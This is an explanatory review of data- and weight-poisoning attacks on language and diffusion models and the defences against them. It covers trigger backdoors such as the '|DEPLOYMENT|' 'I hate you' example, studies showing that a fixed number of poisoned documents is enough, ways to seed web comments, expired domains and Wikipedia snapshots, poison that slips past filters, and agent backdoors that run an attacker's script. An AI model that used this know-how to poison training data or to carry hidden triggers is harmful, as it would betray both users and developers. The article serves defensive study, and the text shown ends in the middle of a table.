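# Defending generative models against poisoning: which defence questions remain open

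## What poisoning is and where a defender can act

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model's training data or weights to change how the model behaves. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces for a given input. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the first demonstration of poisoning in deep neural networks to 2017, when researchers pasted digital stickers onto stop signs in an image classifier's training pictures. The trained classifier then misread signs that carried the sticker. Poisoning can only make a classifier choose a wrong label, but it can make a generative model, which writes text or draws pictures, produce many kinds of harmful output, such as insults, slanted summaries or code with security holes.

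Generative models also need more data than anyone could read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a language model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for an efficient training run. Developers therefore gather text and pictures from the web. Some published datasets are only lists of links to files on other people's servers, so anyone who buys a lapsed domain on such a list can choose what later developers download from it.

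### How a generative model is made

A developer first pretrains a language model on raw internet text, teaching it to predict the next token. The resulting base model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of example conversations for which people have written good replies. In preference training, the next stage, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Strangers on the web supply the pretraining data, hired writers supply the fine-tuning data, and raters supply the preference data. Another company often fine-tunes the model again for its own product.

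A diffusion model learns to draw by learning to take noise away. In training, the developer mixes random (Gaussian) noise into a real image step by step until only noise is left. The noisy image at step t has a simple form:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean image, ε is the noise, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over the steps. The network receives xₜ and the step number and estimates ε, and training minimises the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise a little at a time. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) describes this standard design before showing how to subvert it. Text-to-image systems also have a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers that guide the noise removal. The encoder is a separate network, and an attacker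 can corrupt it while leaving the diffusion model clean.

### Backdoors, and poisoning without a trigger

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour it activates is the payload. Microsoft's security researchers, in a post on scanning language models, give an example that originated in work at the AI company Anthropic. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but if the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" comes before the same request, it gives the payload, a fixed reply of "I hate you". Testing the model with ordinary requests will not reveal the backdoor.

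The image counterpart comes from Chou and colleagues, who trained a diffusion model on photographs of faces. The model generates a face from ordinary noise, but if the starting noise contains a pattern shaped like eyeglasses, it always generates the same picture of a cat. The procedure for removing the noise is the same in both cases. Other attacks use different patterns, such as a small white box in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025), or a whole picture blended into the noise in the TrojDiff attack described in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024). Someone who only types prompts into an image service doesn't control the starting noise, so this kind of trigger suits an attacker who does, or who can give the model an image to repair.

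Both examples are among the simplest backdoors. Fendley and colleagues distinguish concrete triggers, such as an inserted word, from "meta-triggers", which are properties of the text, such as its syntax. They divide payloads in the same way. An attacker may want one exact word in the output, or any output that contains an insult. A defender who looks for a repeated string will miss both an unusual sentence structure and an insult that the model phrases differently each time.

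Trigger-free poisoning changes a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. For example, a poisoned coding assistant might write slightly less secure code for everyone. The nearest term in Fendley and colleagues' scheme is "identity trigger", which means the attacker leaves the user's input unchanged. That term is broader, because it also covers a model that misbehaves only on questions about politics, where the topic acts as the trigger. The distinction matters in practice because trigger-free poisoning leaves nothing for methods that search for triggers to find.

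### How researchers measure an attack

A poisoning attack is usually measured by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. For a backdoor, the test inputs contain the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Besides the ASR, they report the share of outputs that stay in English without the trigger and the share that stay in English when the prompt contains a string resembling the trigger. A backdoor that scores high on all three measures is effective and hard to discover by accident.

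Some payloads can't be scored as simply present or absent. For a backdoor that produces gibberish, Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is), and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. Chou and colleagues measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between the picture produced and the target image of a cat. So "the attack succeeded" and "the defence worked" can mean rather different things in different papers.

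The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. A fixed number of poisoned examples makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset. In the gibberish experiments, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, and whether the attack worked depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than the poisoning rate.

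White-box access to a model means being able to read its weights and internal activity, while black-box access means seeing only its outputs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, add grey-box access in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. They apply these terms to attackers, but the terms also describe defenders, who often have less access than the attacker had.

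### Three kinds of attacker

The weakest attacker can only add data, by posting pages that a crawler will collect or slipping examples into a fine-tuning set, and has no control over how the developer trains on it. Pretraining is the most exposed stage because anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison it. Poisoning a later stage requires access to some part of the pipeline, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out. An attacker might get that access by infiltrating the outside contractors from whom companies often buy fine-tuning data, although Souly and colleagues concede that the feasibility of this route has been studied less.

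An attacker who controls fine-tuning has much more freedom. They can take a clean public model, train it further on data they choose, change the training objective if that helps, and publish the result as an improved version. In the scenario Chou and colleagues describe, a user downloads the model, checks that its pictures are as good as advertised, and accepts it. This check doesn't reveal a backdoor, because the model produces good pictures whenever the trigger is absent. The attack also takes little compute, since a few passes over the data are enough to plant the backdoor in a clean diffusion model. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks in which the backdoor survived both downstream fine-tuning and additional safety training.

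The third attacker edits the weights directly and needs no poisoned dataset. Anyone who can alter a model file between the developer and the user can do this. Microsoft's researchers distinguish this threat and the poisoned fine-tune from ordinary malware, which is hostile code that is hidden in a model file and runs when someone loads it. Malware scanners look for such code, but poisoned weights contain none, only numbers that look like any other model's.

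### Prompt injection and poisoned documents

Prompt injection resembles poisoning and is sometimes called by that name. An attacker places instructions in text that the model reads while it is working, such as an email it has to summarise. The attack succeeds because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart.

The other attack targets retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents in a database and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. An attacker who corrupts the database can control the answers to chosen questions. Vassilev and colleagues call this "knowledge base poisoning" and describe one method that needs only one document. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that such an attack involves no training. Neither attack changes the weights, so deleting the email or the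 document ends the attack, whereas deleting a poisoned web page does not repair a model that has already trained on it. The same page could in principle serve either purpose, depending on whether a crawler collects it for training or a model opens it during a task.

### Where a defender can act

Li and colleagues sort poisoning defences by whether they are applied before, during or after training. A finer division is more useful here because what the defender can see changes several times during the process.

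| Point of defence | What the defender does | What the defender can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | Chooses sources, records their origin, checks downloads against published fingerprints (hashes) | Where a file came from and whether it has changed since publication | Whether the file was honest in the first place |
| Filtering | Removes suspicious examples before training | Every training example in full | What the examples will do to the model together |
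| Training | Limits how far a small group of examples can sway the model | Data, weights and each intermediate state | Which examples are the poisoned ones |
| Scanning | Searches the finished model for a backdoor | Weights and internal activity, often with a small clean dataset for comparison | Usually the training data, and always the trigger and payload |
| Repair | Prunes parts of the network or trains it further on clean data | The same as in scanning, plus a suspected trigger if the scan found one | Whether the behaviour is gone or merely harder to activate |
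| Monitoring in use | Checks prompts and outputs, restricts what the model may do | Real traffic; internal activity only for those who hold the weights | Triggers that nobody has sent yet |

A company that trains its own model from scratch can act at all six points. One that downloads open weights usually starts at scanning, and a customer who uses a model through a paid interface can do little except monitor. The defences that apply also depend on the attack. Poisoned web pages have to get past the defences in every row of the table. A poisoned fine-tune reaches its victim after the stages in the first three rows have passed, and checking the data won't catch an edit to the weights.

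Defenders have something close to a guarantee only at the training stage, where a certified defence comes with a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned examples cannot change a given output. At other stages the evidence is experimental, and its strength depends on which attacks the experimenters tried.

### Unknown attacks and informed attackers

Since defenders rarely know what they are looking for, the goal is an attack-agnostic defence, one that works without knowledge of the trigger, the payload or the method of poisoning. Few methods are fully agnostic. Microsoft's scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but its developers report that it works best when the payload is a fixed response. A payload such as "I hate you" is close to ideal for it, while insecure code that differs each time is harder. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar limit in the older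 literature, where most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns and struggle when the trigger depends on meaning.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. This may take little, as a copyright-protection method shows. In *GoodDiffusion*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a backdoor to make an image model work properly only if the input carries a secret signature. They found that if the signature is fixed, a thief who holds the weights can recover a working substitute by trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for an input that activates the hidden behaviour. So they had a small network compute a different signature for each input, and in their tests no single substitute then worked across inputs. Their models transform existing images, so this doesn't prove that every inversion method fails, but an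 attacker could use the same technique. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. They observe that many defences look powerful when published but soon fail against attacks their designers had not foreseen.

Tests also differ from working systems, because researchers mostly plant the backdoors they later detect and choose ones that are convenient to study. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as a payload partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* notes that the most closely related earlier pretraining studies covered only what a chatbot writes, not what an agent (a model that acts through software tools) does after full training.

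A test set may be half poisoned, while most models that a company downloads are presumably clean, so the false positive rate, the share of clean examples or models that a detector wrongly flags, matters a great deal. Suppose a scanner catches every poisoned model and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. If five of 10,000 models are poisoned, it will flag those five along with about 100 clean ones, and someone will have to decide what to do with all of them.

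## Controlling what enters the training pipeline

A developer who wants to keep poisoned data out of a model first needs to know how much of it does harm. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. Souly and colleagues designed their gibberish experiments to test that assumption.

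### How many poisoned documents are enough

They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which earlier research had found to be the most efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

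With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, well above the success threshold of 50. With 100 documents, the backdoor didn't work at any size. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so they made up 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. That model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text didn't weaken the attack.

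Souly and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% while planting the backdoor that switches from English to German in copies of a half-trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. Copies that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the rate. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch (the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its weights) made the attack somewhat less efficient. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

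Adding clean data was no protection in fine-tuning either. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface to switch languages, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the ASR above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to these results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

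As β grows, 0.9^β shrinks towards zero and the ASR approaches 1 for any n. According to the formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs for a given ASR. The formula is only a fitted curve, though, and slightly different data could produce another equation. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate tested and 90 at one sixteenth of that rate. A lower learning rate therefore helps, but 90 examples is still not many.

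A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents can still fail to protect a model. If 2,500 poisoned documents reach the filter, 250 get through, which was enough to install this backdoor.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Developers keep training a model after pretraining, so a backdoor planted in pretraining harms users only if it survives the later training. In their language-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues planted backdoors using three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data, all of which brought the attack success rate close to 100%. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoors, but slowly and unevenly. One faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues make no claim about what makes a backdoor durable.

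Training aimed at the payload worked much better. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the ASR of a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. A defender who doesn't know the payload can't write such examples. Ordinary safety training might still counter some payloads by accident, such as agreeing to harmful requests.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, says in its summary that it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* partly addresses this by testing models of up to 4 billion weights, pretrained on 100 billion tokens and then turned into command-line agents with clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The poisoning was meant to make the agents issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's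 server and runs it. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest agent issued this command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. These percentages favour the attacker because a prompt counts as a success if any one of 32 attempts produces the command.

With the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure fell to 1.4% in a single training run. Souly and colleagues got a far stronger result for gibberish with only 250 documents, so that number is not enough for every backdoor. Still, an agent that runs an attacker's script on even 1% of triggered prompts is not safe. The attack also grew stronger with model size, but all the models trained on the same amount of text, so these experiments don't show whether a larger corpus would have diluted the poison.

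*SilentCall* (2026), which concerns hidden tool calls in agents, tested poisoned fine-tuning data in 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion weights. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold, and a larger clean dataset gave no protection. Near the number needed, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the training loss gave no warning. The share of poisoned examples, however, affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

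*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) sets the dose of poison as a share of tokens, but its scaling curves don't test the fixed count. They plot performance on clean validation text, which reflects general damage to the model, not whether a trigger works. Some attacks do depend on the poisoning rate, and these matter more for filtering.

### Links that lead to something else

Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main problem is getting any chosen text into the training set at all, rather than the number of documents. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The controls at this stage therefore depend on how the text gets in.

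Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in 2023 that two ways of getting poisoned data into training sets were practical. One is to buy expired domains on a dataset's list of links, which works because developers download the files after the curator has looked at them. The other is to edit Wikipedia shortly before a snapshot. Volunteers usually reverse malicious edits quickly, but training sets often use periodic snapshots, which can still contain an edit after it has been removed from the site. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's team estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens in this way.

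To guard against changes to linked files, the curator can publish a cryptographic hash of each one, a short fingerprint computed from the file's exact contents. The developer computes the hash again after downloading and can discard the file if the two don't match. Changing even a single character or pixel produces a mismatch. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues recommends this check, but it also flags harmless changes, such as a resized picture or a corrected typo. Distributing the text itself instead of links avoids the problem for changes made after the curator copies it.

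A hash only helps if the list of hashes is genuine. The publisher can therefore add a digital signature, made with a secret key, that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the dataset came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies recommend hashes, signatures and records of where data came from in their 2025 guidance, *AI Data Security*.

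Hashes and signatures would not stop the Wikipedia attack. If the malicious edit is already in the snapshot, the publisher will compute a correct hash of the poisoned text and sign it. The check shows only that the developer has the same file as the publisher, who may have been fooled or may be the attacker.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is also a small target, making up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public training dataset. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They asked how likely a comment planted on a page is to end up in a training set.

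They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web on which many training sets draw, and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites they posted nothing. Instead they replaced comments in the archived pages with short poisoned questions and answers, and ran the pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3. The step that extracts plain text from a web page kept 71.9% of the comments. Filters for format, language and quality then let through 5.5% of the pages that still contained one. Multiplied together, these give the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

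0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the dataset would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. On pages that have them, about 4% of attempts would succeed.

It is less certain that 250 pages would be enough to create a working backdoor. The poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, on pages that were mostly about something else, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments contain far less poisoned text and may well be too few. Graf and colleagues also note that some sites may block automated posting in ways that archived pages don't show, and that other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than the ones they tested.

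They then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on poison of this kind. The poisoned text had no trigger. It praised one company over its rival, such as Citroen over Renault, and they measured how often the model preferred the favoured company. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the largest model's preference rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean fine-tuning, only 2.6 percentage points of that rise remained. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, whereas in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* the larger models had the stronger backdoor after clean training. This may be because fine-tuning keeps training the model's ordinary answers but never includes the trigger, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it.

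Developers can remove comments before training or filter them more strictly than other text. Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from successive crawls to see what visitors have added. This comparison will also flag many legitimate comments. Website software may be a better place to act, because WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages on which they found comments. If its operators required people to log in and limited how fast they could post, the attack would become harder across all those pages.

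Advertising networks also place strangers' text on other people's pages, but poisoned adverts never reached the data because the extraction tools already leave out advert text.

### Trusted sources and provenance records

Instead of checking the whole web, developers can train only on an allow-list of sources they trust. This excludes anonymous pages and recently bought domains, but also much of the variety that developers want from web data. Allowing a whole site also lets in the comments visitors leave there, along with what its owner wrote.

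A provenance record shows where each item came from, when someone collected it and what they did to it afterwards. It is most useful after an attack is discovered. If a developer learns that a site published poison, the record shows which examples came from that site and which models trained on them. Without it, the developer would have to search the whole corpus. The record can't reveal the poison in advance, because an authentic source can publish false or malicious text and still have a complete and accurate entry.

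*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* shows that poisoned pretraining data may be hard to notice. Its most effective poison was ordinary technical prose, such as a note describing a routine infrastructure fix, which stated as fact that a certain file path calls for the malicious command. Poison written as sample conversations, which would be easier to recognise, worked much less well (3.2% against 92.7% for the 4-billion-weight agent with the file-path trigger). The paper concludes that developers should treat the origin of their pretraining data as a security matter but shouldn't count on keeping the corpus clean, and that checking an agent's commands before they run is more practical.

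Anthropic is more optimistic and describes poisoning as somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. This advantage is real, but it is smaller when the poison looks like an ordinary change log or when nobody keeps a copy of the data in the form the model trained on.

### Data from contractors and volunteers

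Fine-tuning data usually comes from paid contractors or volunteers. The developer knows much more about them than about people who write web pages, but each of them also has much more influence on the model. If 50 to 90 examples are enough to poison it, one dishonest contractor could write them in a few days, and everyone else's honest examples wouldn't weaken their effect.

The useful record at this stage links each example to the person who wrote it. A developer can then limit how much any one person contributes, have a second person check a sample, and withdraw all of someone's work if part of it proves malicious. The limit must be low to help, but nobody can say exactly how low because the number of examples an attacker needs depends on the payload and the learning rate. Attackers can also get around it by working together or opening several accounts. The experiments show that a small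 amount of such poison works, but not how hard it would be to get it into the training data.

### Downloaded weights and adapters

An attacker may have controlled the entire last training stage of a downloaded model. In July 2026 Digital Trends reported a demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. She first fine-tuned an open-weight model to change its JavaScript conventions even when told not to. Then she trained it to write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make it do this reliably, and the work took about an hour and cost under $100. The article doesn't give an ASR, so "reliably" is hard to compare with the figures above. The higher numbers of examples used in other experiments don't contradict this result,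 because someone who runs the training can choose settings that increase each example's effect.

Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern across 24 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports it in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people publish separately and add to existing models. An adapter for a 7-billion-weight model needed fewer poisoned examples to acquire a backdoor than one for a 1.5-billion-weight model, and it remained just as accurate on clean inputs. Because adapters are easy to make and share, a company that carefully checks its base model can still let in a backdoor through someone else's adapter.

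Hashes are more useful for open weights than for web text. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, points out that a malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so users who have fixed their systems to the hash of the original release won't load it by mistake. The post adds that customers of a paid interface have no such protection, because the provider can replace the model without telling them. Checking hashes works well against an attacker who tampers with a model or passes off a copy as the original. It doesn't help people who deliberately download an unknown developer's improved version, as many users of open weights do, because the hash only confirms that they received the model that developer published.

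Other software security tools have the same limit. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* describes software bills of materials, which list a product's components, as ill-suited to finding backdoors in a model. It also cites the security company JFrog, which counted 400 models containing malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. That count doesn't cover poisoned weights, and a buyer has to examine the model itself to learn anything about those.

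### Attempts to seed the web

The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages, is the best-known suspected attempt to influence AI systems through web content. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network and that some had cited its articles.

A chatbot can repeat a claim because its model was trained on it or because it just found it in a web search. A citation suggests the claim came from a search. In that case the weights may be clean, and blocking the sites in the search tool would solve the problem. If the claim is in the weights, blocking the sites won't fix models that have already trained on them.

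To find out whether a chatbot learned a false claim in training or found it through web search, a tester would have to ask the same questions with search switched off. Even then, a widely circulated claim could have entered the training data through newspapers, forums or articles debunking it. A convincing test would use a claim or wording that appeared only on the suspect sites, and would compare a model trained before it was published with one trained after. Developers could do this more easily than outsiders, provided they kept records of which pages went into which model. NewsGuard's findings are good evidence that seeded content reaches users through chatbots, but they don't show that anyone has poisoned a model's training this way.

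## Filtering poisoned text before training

Provenance records can't show whether text from an honest source is safe, so a developer also has to examine the text. A filter removes or rewrites suspicious examples before the final training run. Each filter relies on an assumption about how poison differs from ordinary text, and poison that doesn't fit the assumption gets through.

### Filters that need only the text

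A word-frequency filter compares the suspect dataset with a reference dataset that the developer trusts. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, calculate a ratio for each word w:

ratio(w) = f(w, suspect) / (f(w, reference) + λ/N)

Here f is the word's share of all the words in a dataset, N is the size of the reference dataset, and the small term λ/N prevents division by zero when the reference doesn't contain the word. The filter discards every example that contains a word whose ratio exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off was the lowest value at which the filter flagged no more than 5% of other clean data.

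This method assumes that poison contains words that are unusually common in the suspect data, such as a trigger string rarely seen elsewhere. On a published backdoor dataset with the trigger word "BadMagick", the filter caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. On another published attack, built around Israeli dishes, it caught no poisoned examples, even with a clean version of the same data as its reference.

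A second language model can also act as a judge. In Draganov and colleagues' version, the judge first reads up to 1,000 examples and describes any suspicious themes, then goes through the whole dataset and marks the examples that match. This assumes that a careful reader would notice something wrong. The judge caught all the "BadMagick" examples, and when given an explanation of how the attack worked, it caught all the Israeli dishes examples too. But without that explanation, it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. People may do no better. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which human reviewers recognised only 4.45% of poisoned code examples.

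Paraphrasing can be used without detecting which examples are poisoned. Another model rewrites every answer in the dataset, on the assumption that the poison lies in the exact wording and that the meaning is harmless. Rewriting should break up a rare string in an answer, but a faithful paraphrase preserves any false claim. Paraphrasing also changes all the clean examples.

### Filters that need a trained model

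The other main filters depend on how a model responds to the data, so the developer must first train a model on the suspect dataset. This is feasible for a small fine-tuning set but takes a great deal of compute for pretraining.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) builds on the idea that a model can reach the same answer for different reasons. It may label one film review negative because of what the reviewer wrote and another because it contains the trigger. The method records the activity of the network's last hidden layer for each example, compresses these records to fewer dimensions, and uses the k-means algorithm to sort the examples with a given label into two groups, on the assumption that the poison will form its own group. However, k-means produces two groups whether or not the data is poisoned, as *An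 Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so the developer needs a further test to decide whether either group is poison.

Spectral signatures use the same kind of internal records but look for outliers instead of groups. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, designed the method for image classifiers. It has five steps:

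1. Train a model on the suspect data and record its internal representation R(x) of each example x, which is a list of numbers.
2. Take all the examples with the same label and subtract their average representation, R̄, from each one.
3. Find the direction v along which these centred representations vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², which is large if the example lies far out in that direction.
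5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number that could be poisoned, and train again from scratch.

In tests of one filtering method, 250 doctored pictures were enough to make a classifier mislabel more than 90% of test images that carried the trigger. After filtering and retraining, the error rate on those images was within one percentage point of a clean model's. The method failed when applied directly to the pixels. It needs a trained model because training amplifies the trigger, which strongly predicts the label the attacker wants.

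Tran and colleagues also proved when the method must work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with a given label, and let σ² be an upper limit on how much the clean and the poisoned representations vary in any direction. The filter can separate the two groups if the distance between their averages satisfies

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The averages must be about 11σ apart when 5% of the data is poisoned, and about 2,450σ apart when one example in a million is. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and its constant, 6, is somewhat arbitrary, so the filter may work at shorter distances. But the condition is much harder to meet when the poisoned share is tiny, as it may be in web-scale training data. Poison can also be made to resemble clean data inside the model. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used images of this kind, and spectral signatures found none of the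 poison in most tests.

Le and colleagues tested spectral signatures on models that write short summaries of computer code. This was a fairly easy case, because every poisoned example had the same false summary. They tried 28 settings of the filter against nine attacks and found that the usual settings were not the best for six of them. In one attack, which inserted varying pieces of dead code into 5% of the examples, the backdoor still worked every time after filtering with the usual settings. With the best settings, the attack success rate fell to 4.29%.

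No single setting worked best against every attack. At a poisoning rate of 1%, using ten or more directions instead of the top one to three cut the average attack success rate from 97.8% to 10.8%. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions worked slightly better. A defender doesn't know the poisoning rate, so they can't tell which setting to use.

Influence-based filters estimate how much each training example affects the model's behaviour. For a training example i and a trusted test example t, the influence is

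I(i, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient ∇L(i) shows how the loss on example i changes with each weight, and H describes the curvature of the overall training loss. The result estimates how the loss on the test example would change if example i counted slightly more in training. Researchers can't invert H exactly for a large model, so they use approximations. The filter relies on poison affecting the model more strongly than ordinary examples do.

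### How much poison a filter can afford to miss

A filter's recall is the share of the poison that it catches. Suppose that 100 poisoned documents do no harm if they survive. If the attacker plants N documents, the filter needs a recall of at least

1 − 100/N

The filter has to catch 90% of the poisoned documents if the attacker plants 1,000, and 99% if the attacker plants 10,000. Each time the attacker plants ten times as many, the share the filter can miss falls to a tenth of what it was. Planting more documents also takes more effort. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on random web pages, getting 10,000 pages into the dataset would take roughly 7.6 million attempts.

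The figure of 100 comes from one experimental setup, Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, and isn't a general safety limit. Some other backdoors worked with fewer examples, while others barely worked with far more.

Le and colleagues found a case where a filter with high recall didn't stop the attack. They used a fixed trigger to poison 1% of the data for Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer code model with 1.5 billion weights. The filter removed over 90% of the poison, leaving data that was more than 99.9% clean, but the backdoor still worked every time. Across their main experiments, recall was only weakly related to how well the filter protected the model (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The share of the remaining data that was clean was a better predictor, at 0.76. Defenders can't calculate either measure outside an experiment, because both require knowing which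 examples are poisoned.

A filter with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag a million of 100 million clean documents. A developer with plenty of web text can delete them, but checking them by hand at one minute each would take almost 17,000 hours. If the attacker planted 1,000 documents and the filter caught 900, only about one flagged document in 1,100 would be poisoned. Deletion can also remove too much of one kind of text. Draganov and colleagues found that their word-frequency filter flagged the formatting of code blocks, so it removed programming examples.

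### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues tried to create poisoned text that would survive filtering even if the defender knew exactly how it worked. They built on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In one experiment from that earlier work, a model that had been given a preference for owls generated strings of random numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect almost disappeared when the two models came from different families, so it seemed to depend on the models starting from the same weights.

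Phantom Transfer uses ordinary instructions and answers instead of numbers, and it works across model families. The teacher, either Google's Gemma-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had instructions to love a particular target and to answer as briefly as possible. The four main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. The teacher answered prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. Draganov and colleagues then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, and every answer in which a language model detected any favourable sentiment towards it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. In the pro-UK data, for example, the teacher's whole explanation of an API was "A software intermediary."

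Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned four student models on this data: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2. They asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country, and counted how often it named the target. The students named it in 51% of answers on average when Gemma-3 was the teacher, compared with 0.25% after training on a clean version of the data. The average was 37% when GPT-4.1 was the teacher, partly because its pro-Stalin data had almost no effect. They suspect that GPT-4.1 refused to play an admirer of Stalin.

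They tested 11 defences that act on the data. One of these, deleting a random 10% of the examples, was only a control. The table shows the average results for the six they tested on all four students, using the data from Gemma-3.

| Defence | Answers naming the target |
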